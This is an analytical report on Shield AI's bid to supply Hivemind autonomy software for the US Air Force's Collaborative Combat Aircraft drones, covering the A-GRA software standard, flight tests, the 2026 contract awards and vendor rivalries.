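# Shield AI's bid to supply autonomy software for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

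## The drone wingman program and its separately bought software

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed, semi-autonomous jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to fly with its crewed fighters, through a program of the same name. In June 2026 it gave production contracts for the jets to Anduril Industries and General Atomics. It is running a separate competition for the software that will direct the jets on their missions. Shield AI, an American defense company, is one of three contenders with Air Force funding in that competition. Its product, Hivemind, is software for flying aircraft without a pilot.

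The idea began as the "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a fighter and takes direction from the pilot. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists the missions under consideration as air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare (such as jamming), targeting and reconnaissance. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) adds decoy missions. The pilot gives a general instruction and the CCA works out how to fly, while people decide whether to use weapons.

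### Why the Air Force wants about 1,000

By 2022 the Air Force had less than half as many aircraft as in 1990, and roughly 80 percent of its fighters had exceeded their design service lives, according to *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An F-35 then cost the Pentagon $80 million to $110 million, excluding research and upkeep, and arrived two to three years after it was ordered. In a war with China over Taiwan, the Air Force could lose fighters much faster than factories could replace them.

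A cheaper jet with no pilot aboard would let the Air Force put more aircraft in the air and send them on riskier missions. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force chief of staff, argued in 2023 that an adversary facing many more targets has to decide whether each one is worth a missile.

Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, reached the figure of 1,000 CCAs by assuming two for each of 500 advanced fighters. He called it a "planning assumption", useful for working out bases, training and maintenance. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service's statement on the June 2026 awards, still gives a goal of approximately 1,000 aircraft, more than 150 of them by the end of the decade. Those 150 or so are Increment 1, the program's first batch.

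The price of each aircraft is classified. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, told reporters that the service was meeting or beating its target of one-third the price of an F-35, or less than about $30 million per aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. A third of the F-35 prices in the CSIS analysis would be $27 million to $37 million, so Helfrich's figure is near the low end of that range. It may not cover a combat-ready aircraft, because the Air Force buys the mission software under other contracts and, as CSIS noted, expensive sensors can push even a cheap airframe past $25 million.

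Whether $30 million is cheap depends on the comparison, since an earlier Air Force research effort aimed for a $3 million aircraft. CSIS warned that program managers would constantly be tempted to pay a little more for a little more performance. The Air Force does expect to save money after purchase, because crews would train with CCAs mostly in simulation and the airframes would fly less and wear out more slowly.

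### The two aircraft and their two kinds of software

General Atomics' FQ-42A, or Dark Merlin, grew out of the XQ-67A, an experimental jet that first flew in February 2024 and favors endurance over speed and maneuverability. The CCA prototype first flew in August 2025. Anduril's FQ-44A, or Fury, started at Blue Force Technologies, a small North Carolina company that Anduril bought in September 2023. Both designations began with a Y, the Air Force's mark for a prototype, until the production awards, so the aircraft appear in accounts of test flights as the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

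Each aircraft comes with its own platform autonomy, which the Air Force usually calls "flight autonomy". This software keeps the aircraft stable, controlled and airworthy. Mission autonomy is the software that makes tactical choices during a flight, such as where to patrol, how to hold formation and how to respond to a threat. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) makes the same distinction. Bradley, a retired F-16 pilot, works for Shield AI and has a commercial reason to rank mission autonomy alongside the aircraft, but the definitions match the Air Force's.

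At takeoff, for example, a human operator tells the CCA to take flight, the mission autonomy turns that direction into a command, and the platform autonomy performs the takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. In the air, the mission autonomy might then choose a patrol route while the platform autonomy flies each turn and keeps the jet under control.

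Mission autonomy gets harder when several aircraft fly together. In November 2026, Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs running Hivemind had flown in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Mission autonomy software must track what the other jets and the opponent are doing, which platform autonomy does not need to do.

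Platform autonomy can also handle parts of a flight alone. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point before Hivemind took over, according to Anduril in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

### How A-GRA separates them

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, allows one company's mission autonomy to run on another company's jet. Liu and Noble (2026) describe it as a "platform agnostic messaging standard" in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, a set of Air Force briefing slides. More than 30 companies took part in the consortium behind it. The consortium also produced reference code and a software development kit for mission autonomy vendors, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft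 Program*.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) sets out who does what. In order, the work goes like this:

1. The aircraft maker builds a jet whose platform autonomy can accept instructions and return information in the form that A-GRA prescribes.
2. The mission autonomy vendor writes software that uses the same form. It can ask for a maneuver without knowing how that particular jet moves its control surfaces.
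3. The aircraft maker installs the vendor's software and makes the two parts work together.
4. In flight, a human command reaches the mission autonomy, which works out what to do and instructs the platform autonomy. The platform autonomy flies the aircraft, and information on the jet's condition and progress comes back.

The standard therefore specifies how mission autonomy, platform autonomy, command and control, and mission systems such as sensors connect, but leaves the tactics open. The slides by Liu and Noble mention traffic for updating the mission plan, handling errors and managing "geozones", which are defined areas of airspace. Radio messages among a CCA, the people commanding it and other aircraft include acknowledgments, authorizations and status reports.

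The CCA program also uses a related message standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI). The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) defines two broad kinds of message: commands and shared information about the situation. It does not specify the hardware, operating system, message encoding or network, so two programs can differ on all of these and still use messages with the same meaning.

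Within these limits a vendor can rewrite how its software picks a route or holds formation, correct a weakness that pilots have noticed, or add a new tactic, all without changing the aircraft. This matters because proving that an aircraft's software is safe to fly is slow and laborious, and CSIS observed that both government and industry tend to freeze the code once they have that approval. Under A-GRA the Air Force can certify the flight-critical part, leave it largely alone, and let the mission autonomy change around it. If a new tactic needs something the platform autonomy cannot accept, such as a maneuver outside its limits, the aircraft maker presumably has to change its code too.

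Much of the standard is now public. The U.S. Air Force announced its publication in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) dates the publication to late July 2026. The briefing slides from June describe the releasable material as an interface document and a test harness, which is software that checks whether a product follows the standard.

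Programs can tailor parts of A-GRA to their own needs, so outsiders cannot tell from the general standard exactly what the FQ-42A and FQ-44A exchange with their mission software. Even less information is available about test results. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, from February 2026, states that the standard works across both aircraft but gives no data on failed messages, delays or the engineering hours each installation took.

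### Why buy the software separately, and what it costs

The Air Force calls the arrangement "software sold separately". The basic argument for it is that a single contract for the aircraft and the software might force the Air Force to take weak software to get a good jet, or the reverse. Separate contracts also let in companies that could never afford to build a fighter-sized aircraft, and Shield AI is competing in Increment 1 without supplying either airframe. CSIS added that software trouble has frequently delayed programs run by contractors whose main business is hardware.

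The other worry is dependence on one supplier. If only one company understands an aircraft's software, it can charge what it likes for changes, and replacing that company may require an expensive redesign. Because the government owns A-GRA, the Air Force can in principle replace the mission autonomy and keep the jets. Helfrich said the February tests prove "we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The tests showed that two vendors' products can work through the standard, each on a different jet. Nobody can yet test the harder question of whether the Air Force could realistically drop a supplier after its pilots have trained with that supplier's software for years.

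Claims about speed need the most care because the published figures describe different tasks. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's public web page, says that autonomy software can move between platforms in "hours rather than months". One measurement of that size covers a narrower task. In a laboratory, swapping a human-machine interface, the part an operator sees and uses, took under five hours where it had once taken four months, according to Col. John Dayton, quoted by Taylor (2025) in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*.

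Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integration on a new aircraft takes weeks. In 2024, Shield AI's chief executive had given a figure of 180 days for the Kratos Firejet, a smaller drone. Before Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A, an Anduril executive said the two companies had been working closely together for "several months", The Aviationist reported. A first installation on a combat jet probably takes months. Later changes should be much faster. In that February 2026 flight, the YFQ-44A switched from Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice for Mission Autonomy without landing, though engineers had already prepared the aircraft for both.

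The standard removes some of the integration work, and most of the rest falls to the aircraft maker. For the FQ-44A, Anduril has to install software from a company that competes with Anduril's own product. According to a speaker quoted in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness*, making software agents for military autonomy has been less difficult than connecting them to older hardware and data links, and to requirements written without autonomy in mind.

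A-GRA also needs work. Liu and Noble list "high-priority gaps" and technical debt (earlier shortcuts that engineers must repair) among the priorities for the next phase. They also describe how programs that adopted UCI, a common standard, added their own extensions, so their systems now need translation to exchange messages. If CCA vendors did the same with A-GRA, the Air Force would be paying for custom integration again.

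There is a reasonable case for not separating the aircraft from its software. Apple and SpaceX design hardware and software together, as does DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market. Skydio, an American drone maker, argues in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack* that building the whole system lets it optimize perception, planning and control together. Skydio has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells complete systems, and its drones do very different work from a fighter's wingman. But its technical point holds, because mission autonomy that reaches the aircraft only through a standard interface can use only what that interface exposes. A standard that specifies too much would also hold back every vendor.

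Separate suppliers also make it harder to determine who is responsible when something fails. A dangerous maneuver could result from a bad order from the mission autonomy, platform autonomy that carried out a good order badly, an error in the message between them, or the way the aircraft maker installed the software. A-GRA defines who builds and installs each part, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for an accident.

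A General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after takeoff in April 2026, and the company's prototypes stayed on the ground for about six weeks before flights resumed with a software fix. Air & Space Forces Magazine did not report whose software needed the fix or which company was responsible. The Air Force is still extending A-GRA's provisions for handling failures, and has brought in Merlin Labs, an aircraft autonomy company, to work on how an aircraft detects a fault, recovers and adapts its mission, according to FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

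## What Hivemind does and what it has shown in flight

Shield AI calls Hivemind an "AI pilot" that can move from one kind of aircraft to another. An ordinary autopilot follows a preplanned route. According to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), Hivemind can reroute around obstacles, respond to unexpected conditions and carry out tactics with other aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. The company also says in *Hivemind* that the software works while an enemy is jamming GPS and communications. According to Bradley, Hivemind had flown on or been integrated with more than 20 platforms by March 2026, including a helicopter, the Airbus UH-72A Lakota.

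Public flight tests support some of these claims much better than others. Hivemind has flown several different types of aircraft, including a CCA prototype, and has rerouted in flight. The evidence for teamwork is newer and consists of one flight with several real CCAs and earlier tests in which some of the aircraft were simulated. There is little evidence that Hivemind could keep a group of combat jets working under heavy jamming. Nearly all the accounts come from Shield AI, its partners or its military customers, who report that the software finished its tasks but rarely publish how well it did them.

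### How the software works

*Delivering Hivemind* (Burtness, 2023), written by a Shield AI employee, gives one of the fuller public explanations of the design, though some details may have changed since. A perception component uses sensor data to estimate the aircraft's position and motion and to map its surroundings. Together these form a continually updated "world model". Planning components compare this model with the mission's objectives and with safety requirements, then choose the next action. The cycle repeats hundreds of times a second. People set the goal and can give the aircraft a new task at any point.

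Shield AI's *The ultimate autonomy catalog* lists algorithms for task planning, behavior planning and motion planning. In robotics, task planning usually means choosing the next job, behavior planning means choosing how to do it, and motion planning means finding a path the vehicle can physically follow. If a pilot tells a CCA to guard an area and an unknown aircraft approaches, the software might choose to intercept it, decide which side to approach from, and calculate the turns and speeds. On a CCA, the resulting commands go through A-GRA to the platform autonomy.

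Hivemind combines hand-written rules with learned behavior, though the phrase "AI pilot" may suggest a single neural network that learned to fly. For a 2024 Navy contract, Shield AI described starting with basic behaviors and adding group tactics through expert systems and reinforcement learning. An expert system applies rules that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program practices repeatedly, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study of its work on a modified F-16, says learning is used "where appropriate."

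Shield AI's public descriptions do not specify which of Hivemind's behaviors on a CCA are learned, which matters to anyone who has to approve the software. Engineers can read a hand-written rule and see what it will do, but the rule covers only the situations its programmers anticipated. A learned behavior may be a better tactic than any they would have written, but it may also depend on a quirk of the simulator that is absent in real flight.

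Burtness set out a development cycle that addresses part of this problem:

1. Engineers identify a new capability or a fault to fix.
2. They turn the goal into acceptance criteria, with "analyzers", which are programs that check whether the software meets them.
3. They write the software.
4. They run it in simulation, with users taking part, until the analyzers confirm success.
5. They repeat the work in a laboratory with prototype vehicles.
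6. They fly it with users.

Engineers use the same analyzers in the simulator, the laboratory and the air, so they can see where real performance differs from simulated. Military pilots also fly with and against the software, and Shield AI uses those sessions to improve it. However, the analyzers check only the criteria they are given. An analyzer can confirm that two jets kept their spacing, but it can't detect that the formation was a poor choice unless someone included a measure for that.

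Shield AI also uses run-time assurance components that monitor autonomous behavior during flight, following the industry standard ASTM F3269-21, according to its *Hivemind Solutions*. In the usual form of run-time assurance, a simple, well-tested monitor watches a complicated program and hands control to a safe backup if the program approaches a limit. Shield AI does not list the limits it would enforce on a CCA, but a monitor of this kind could plausibly stop a jet from descending too low or leaving its permitted airspace. Run-time assurance does not assess whether a tactic is wise, which is much harder.

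Shield AI also sells its tools to companies that want to build their own autonomy software. Honeywell Aerospace used them to fly a small multirotor drone in mid-June 2026 after about six weeks of work, which would have taken an estimated 54 weeks without the tools (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). In a July demonstration, the drone rerouted around a no-fly zone and returned to base. In October, a scout aircraft used Honeywell's own AI model to find and track a target, then sent the location to a second aircraft, which flew there and delivered a payload.

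The Honeywell work shows fairly clearly that Hivemind supplies route planning, mission management and communication between aircraft, and that it can accommodate another company's sensors and models. The time saved is harder to judge, because the 54 weeks are an estimate for work that nobody did. A small multirotor is also far easier to modify and get into the air than a combat jet.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

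Part of Shield AI's record comes from Heron Systems, which it bought in 2021, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Heron had won the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in 2020 by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In the trials, AI programs flew simulated F-16s in close combat.

DARPA then moved the work to a real aircraft through its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. In early December 2022, the program's developers loaded their AI software into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and flew it several times over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) presented the flights as proof that AI agents can control a full-scale fighter. In 2023, the X-62A flew dogfighting tests against a human pilot.

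Shield AI's timeline lists the first AI-piloted F-16 and the first AI dogfight among its milestones. The company contributed to both, but other organizations shared the work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists Calspan, Cubic, EpiSci and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works as industry partners alongside Shield AI, and Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as academic partners.

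Shield AI's role is clearest in the flight of May 2, 2024, when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, is the Air Force's account of the flight. The software on board was Shield AI's and had been trained by reinforcement learning. Brett Darcey, a Shield AI executive, told DefenseScoop that it was a direct descendant of the program Heron won with in 2020. A safety pilot sat behind Kendall for the whole flight, ready to take over.

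These flights are good evidence that a learned program can control a fighter through hard maneuvers, but weaker evidence that one can do the CCA job. A dogfight takes place within visual range and requires fast, precise control of one aircraft. On a CCA, the platform autonomy does most of that flying, while the mission autonomy must coordinate several jets against opponents that may be many miles away and only partly visible to sensors.

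### The MQ-20 and BQM-177A tests

Shield AI got closer to the CCA job by flying Hivemind on surrogates, existing aircraft that stand in for a CCA. One was General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, a large uncrewed jet. Shield AI (2025) said it invested its own resources in the work.

The MQ-20 first flew with Hivemind at Orange Flag 25-1, an Air Force test exercise at Edwards on February 19–21, 2025. The Aviationist's *MQ-20 Avenger Flies Autonomously with Hivemind AI at Orange Flag* (2025) reported that government-supplied software flew the jet and then passed control to Hivemind. Hivemind followed waypoints, held set headings, speeds and altitudes, and avoided restricted zones, according to Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests*. Operators sent it typed commands. These tasks are basic, and completing them mainly showed that Hivemind could direct a jet of that size.

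A second test in June 2025 added tactics. The MQ-20 flew in formation and on a combat air patrol, in which aircraft guard an area against intruders, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Advances Combat-Ready Autonomy with Second MQ-20 Avenger Flight*. Its partner was a digital twin, a simulated copy of the same aircraft. This let Shield AI test the logic of flying as a pair without risking a collision, but a simulated wingman is affected by turbulence or loses sight of its leader only if someone programs those effects into the simulation.

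That same month, General Atomics announced that the MQ-20 had completed a simulated shoot-down on June 11 using both government software and Shield AI's. *Newest Groundbreaking GA-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down* (2025) mentions the government's software first and does not clearly credit Hivemind with the kill, so the flight is weak evidence of what Hivemind can do. In another 2025 flight, the MQ-20 switched in the air between Hivemind and TacACE, General Atomics' own autonomy software, according to *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

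The Navy ran a separate series of tests, partly to inform its thinking about CCAs. It used the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target made by Kratos that normally imitates an anti-ship cruise missile. Two of them flew at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California on August 5, 2025. One tested new control laws, the rules that translate a command into movement of the aircraft, and the other added some autonomous behaviors, according to Scott in *USN demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A subsonic target*. The test also included handing control to Hivemind, a delicate step because two pieces of software must agree on which of them is flying the aircraft.

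On December 11, 2025, Hivemind flew two real BQM-177A target drones in a mission with a virtual F/A-18 as their lead and two virtual adversary aircraft. The F/A-18 directed the drones to defend patrol locations, and the drones maneuvered in response when the adversaries tried to enter those areas. This account comes from the customer, the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), in *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*.

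This was a stronger test of teamwork than the MQ-20's flight with its digital twin because both aircraft were real. The opposition was weaker than live opposition would have been. Shield AI (2026) called the adversaries "constructive", which in military simulation normally means that a computer generates them and no person is at the controls. NAVAIR reported that the BQM-177As responded as their tasking required, but did not say whether they stopped the intruders.

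Veronica Wesson, a Navy team lead, said it was the first time "we're flying a fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. The range here is the aircraft's distance from its operator, whereas in beyond-visual-range combat it is the distance to an enemy. Wesson also said the work took 16 months, including modifying the aircraft and fitting new equipment. That is probably a better guide to how long a first installation on a military jet takes than Honeywell's six weeks.

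### The first flight on a CCA, February 2026

Hivemind first flew on a CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A, over the Mojave Desert. The two companies announced the flight on February 26, 2026, about four months after the aircraft itself first flew. According to Anduril's account, published by ASDNews as *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI*, engineers from both companies prepared by running Hivemind together with the jet's flight control software in many simulations. They then repeated the work with actual hardware connected to the simulation.

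After the YFQ-44A flew itself to the starting point, Hivemind flew it through a series of test cards, each describing a maneuver or check. Anduril then switched the jet to Lattice, which flew the same test points before the aircraft landed safely.

The February flight involved one jet on a planned set of tasks. Shield AI reported that Hivemind completed every test point, including updates to the mission while it was under way and "initial operational behaviors". Bradley later described the result as "full mission autonomy", which overstates the evidence. The harder parts of a CCA's job had yet to be tested, and Anduril listed flights with several aircraft, weapons integration and work with crewed fighters as the next phase.

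The flight came close to an ideal comparison of the rival products Hivemind and Lattice. Both flew the same aircraft through the same test points on the same sortie, so differences in weather or airframe would have mattered little. Both passed, but an outsider cannot rank them because neither company published how accurately its software flew, how long each task took or how often a person had to step in. Anduril wrote only that Hivemind "performed as expected". The Air Force presumably has data that would help rank them.

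Switching between two vendors' software in the air was also not entirely new, since the MQ-20 had switched between Hivemind and TacACE in 2025. The advance was doing it on an aircraft the Air Force was preparing to buy, through the standard it intends to use.

### Several CCAs together, October 2026

Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation on October 26, 2026, according to a Shield AI statement reported in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs In Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). Stassis described the formation flight as the first time CCAs had flown this way. It came weeks after an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44A in flight.

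Beyond visual range, they carried out counter-air tactics, which are ways of defeating enemy aircraft. At that distance, pilots rely on radar and shared data to find an opponent. A group of jets might spread out to watch more sky, or one might track a target while another turns away from danger. Each jet's best move depends on what the others do, so the software has to divide the work among them and revise that division as positions change.

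This is the strongest public evidence for Hivemind as CCA software. Eight months earlier, Hivemind had flown one YFQ-44A through introductory tasks. This time it coordinated real CCAs in something much closer to their intended mission. Real aircraft in formation must handle small position errors, message delays and the risk of collision, none of which a digital twin fully reproduces.

The difficulty of the October test depends on what the CCAs flew against. Experienced pilots in live fighters would change their tactics, hide their intentions and look for predictable behavior in the software to exploit. Computer-generated aircraft on a known course would mainly test whether the CCAs could coordinate. Shield AI's claim about formation flight and beyond-visual-range tactics is consistent with either kind of opponent. It also does not show whether the tactics would have worked, because jets can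 execute a maneuver correctly and still lose the engagement.

A Shield AI vice president also said the joint process for releasing aircraft software and Hivemind was nearing the point where the Air Force could fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to Lenta.ru's *Ведомые БПЛА ВВС США выполнили совместные маневры воздушного боя* (2026), a Russian summary of the Defense News report. If Shield AI reaches that point, the Air Force could correct a weakness soon after an opponent found it, but an overnight change would still need enough testing to show that it had broken nothing else.

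### Jamming and lost links

Shield AI's promise that Hivemind keeps working under jamming rests largely on evidence from other aircraft. The company quotes a Ukrainian operator of the V-BAT, its reconnaissance drone, who describes flying deep into Russian-held territory, always without GPS. The claim is plausible, and use in war is more convincing than a test-range demonstration, but this is an anonymous endorsement on a sales page, with no figures for how many missions succeeded or drones were lost.

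In a July 2026 test that dealt more directly with electronic warfare, Hivemind flew a Green Wolf, an uncrewed aircraft made by the defense company L3Harris, on a live test range. L3Harris software called DiSCO detected and analyzed electromagnetic threats, and Hivemind directed the aircraft in response without human intervention, according to L3Harris (2026). The test showed that Hivemind could act on warnings from another company's electronic warfare system, but not whether it could handle losing its own GPS signal or radio links.

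That problem is likely to be worse for CCAs than for a single reconnaissance drone. A V-BAT that loses its link can, in principle, continue its route and return with its pictures. CCAs that lose their links may no longer have current information on where their partners are, which target each is covering or whether the pilot has changed the plan. Each jet would have to predict what the others were doing from the last information it received, and those predictions become less accurate the longer the links are down. A convincing test would cut the links partway through a tactic like those of October, with live opponents, and measure how long the jets stayed coordinated.

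## How the Air Force chose its vendors, and Shield AI's ties to the aircraft makers

The Air Force kept the names of its CCA software vendors secret for more than a year and a half. It had publicly chosen Anduril and General Atomics to build prototype aircraft in April 2024. That July, officials disclosed that five companies were working on mission autonomy, as Albon (2024) reported in *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*. The officials withheld the companies' names, citing security concerns.

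The press learned two of the vendors' names from anonymous sources in September 2025. Trimble's *RTX, Shield AI Win Autonomy Roles For U.S. Air Force CCAs* first reported that RTX and Shield AI would supply the software. Breaking Defense's *RTX, Shield AI picked to give Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomous capabilities* (2025) confirmed this with two sources of its own. RTX's software would go on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44A. One source added that the competition had eliminated Anduril's own software. The Air Force declined to comment, and all four companies referred questions to it.

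On February 12, 2026, the U.S. Air Force confirmed the two vendors and the pairings but did not name the companies that had lost. Anduril later said it had learned in mid-2025 that it would not be in the next stage of prototyping, according to Defence Industry Europe. The anonymous sources were therefore right on every main point, including Anduril's elimination.

Shield AI won testing work in this round. Shield AI (2026) described it as support for "Technology Maturity and Risk Reduction", the stage when companies develop and test prototypes for the Pentagon before it commits to production. Later that February, Helfrich said the Air Force would choose both the aircraft and the software by the end of the year, FlightGlobal (2026) reported. The Air Force decided on the aircraft in June, four months early. For the software, it brought Anduril back in and put off choosing one main supplier until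 2027.

### The June 2026 awards

On June 17, 2026, the U.S. Air Force awarded six companies six-year contracts for mission autonomy software. The Air Force can order software licenses from any of the six, and the companies can compete for individual projects, such as a future one for command and control that Helfrich mentioned.

It then gave three of the six, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, funded options to get software ready for Increment 1.

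| Company | Increment 1 aircraft | Software funded in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | FQ-44A | Lattice for Mission Autonomy |
| RTX's Collins Aerospace | None | Sidekick |
| Shield AI | None | Hivemind |
| General Atomics | FQ-42A | None |
| Lockheed Martin | None | None |
| Northrop Grumman | None | None |

The Air Force said it picked the three for their ability to meet its schedule and cost requirements, so the award is weak evidence of software quality. Shield AI may have better software than Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, but the Air Force could have given the same reasons for choosing a company whose software was just cheaper or closer to ready.

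The funded work has two six-month phases. In the first, each company tries to bring its software as close as it can to the standard for initial operating capability (IOC), the point at which the Air Force considers a new system ready for its first operational use. The Air Force then assesses each company's progress and keeps "either one or two vendors" for the second phase, Helfrich said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. By the end of that phase, in summer 2027, a company will need to meet the IOC standard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Air Force will choose a primary mission autonomy provider for Increment 1.

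If the Air Force keeps two companies after the first phase, Shield AI could finish second and still catch up. If it keeps only one, the contest would effectively end about half a year before the planned selection, and the remaining company would mostly be working to meet the IOC standard. The Air Force would save the cost of a second vendor but lose much of its bargaining power.

The six months following the June announcement end in mid-December 2026. As of December 5, the Air Force had announced no cut. It was preparing to fly both CCAs that month in an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The article also gives a new name for the General Atomics jet, Vengeance, in place of Dark Merlin. A spokesperson would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes and promised only "limited details" afterward.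 The exercise could give the Air Force new evidence at about the time it has to assess the three companies, though the Air Force has not publicly linked the exercise to that assessment.

### What a "production contract" is worth

Shield AI (2026) called the June award a "production contract" to implement Hivemind for the CCA program. The term is accurate, but the Air Force uses it for all six companies in the pool. Shield AI also has a funded option, as do Anduril and Collins, which puts the three ahead of General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Shield AI's announcement left out the two phases and the selection due in 2027, so a reader could easily mistake the June award for the final one.

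The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if a vendor delivers a combat capability that meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback. It calls this an "award fee exposure strategy" and says combat performance will also count. Until CCAs are used in combat, the Air Force will presumably judge vendors on what airmen report from exercises and simulation. It did not disclose how much of the fee is at risk or how pilots' opinions will determine the payment.

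The arrangement gives a vendor a reason to keep fixing its software after the sale. It also rewards software that pilots like and understand, which may not be the software that wins engagements. Anduril seems to have prepared for this. It worked with former operators on tools for planning a mission, monitoring it in flight and reviewing it afterward, partly so that pilots can see why a CCA made a decision.

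Even the company that wins in 2027 could lose the work later. The Air Force can buy licenses from the other five if it needs to switch, and Helfrich said it plans a large fly-off "at the three-year point" to compare the software available from the pool. It would then decide whether to stay with the first winner. If the three years run from June 2026, the fly-off would come in mid-2029, about two years after the selection. This would give Shield AI another chance if it loses in 2027, but the first winner would still have a considerable advantage, with two years of feedback from the squadrons using its software.

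### Anduril as partner and competitor

Anduril builds the aircraft on which Hivemind first flew as CCA software, installs Hivemind on it, and sells a competing product. This conflict of interest was smaller when the work began. In late 2025, Anduril's software was out of the official program, and Anduril needed Hivemind to work in order to show what its aircraft could do on a mission, so helping Shield AI helped Anduril win the aircraft contract.

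Anduril was meanwhile spending its own money to replace the software that had lost. In its announcement of the February 2026 flight, published by ASDNews, Anduril said a dedicated team had spent the past year trying to build "the absolute best mission autonomy for air dominance product, period." The rebuilt Lattice first flew on the YFQ-44A on February 24, and by June it was competing with Hivemind for the same contract. Anduril said of its return that it had both won and lost contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*.

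Anduril still has a strong reason to make Hivemind work well on its aircraft. The Air Force has not decided how to divide aircraft orders between Anduril and General Atomics, and Helfrich said the split will depend partly on delivering "capability at speed and scale". If Hivemind becomes the primary software and runs badly on the FQ-44A, Anduril could lose aircraft sales to General Atomics. Anduril also presumably earns far more from a jet than from a software license. Nothing public suggests that it has openly obstructed Hivemind.

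A milder kind of favoritism is easier to imagine. Shield AI needs flight time, help from engineers who know the FQ-44A, and quick fixes for problems in the aircraft. Anduril controls much of this, and its own team needs the same things. If one fault affects Hivemind and another affects Lattice in the same week, someone at Anduril may have to decide which to fix first.

Anduril's engineers also watch Hivemind fly and may learn where it struggles, while Shield AI has no comparable view of Lattice unless Anduril or the Air Force provides one. Anduril could keep its integration engineers apart from the team building Lattice. Neither its February announcement nor the Air Force's June statement mentions such a barrier, though contracts that are not public could include one.

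### General Atomics, Collins and Sidekick

Collins has the simplest position of the three contenders because it is not selling the Air Force a CCA. Its software, Sidekick, first flew on the YFQ-42A in February 2026 and directed the jet for more than four hours. Sidekick had the aircraft carry out commands from a person on the ground "with high accuracy", General Atomics said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

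RTX (2026) also wrote that the test paired uncrewed aircraft with crewed fighters. It did not identify the fighters or say what they did, and it described an operator on the ground managing the flight, so this is weak evidence of teamwork with a pilot in the air. Like Hivemind's first CCA flight later that month, the test mainly showed that the software could direct the jet through A-GRA. No published measurements allow a comparison of the two.

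General Atomics has less reason than Anduril to favor one contender. Its own software did not get a funded option in June, so it has no product in the current competition. It has spent more time with Sidekick on the CCA, but it also knows Hivemind from the 2025 flights on its MQ-20. Those flights should help its engineers work with Shield AI's, though the YFQ-42A is a different aircraft with different platform autonomy.

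Because General Atomics is in the pool, it could later sell licenses to the Air Force or enter the fly-off. It would have a better chance if no other company's software had become too entrenched by then. For now, it needs to sell aircraft more than software, so it wants the FQ-42A to fly well with whichever software the Air Force buys.

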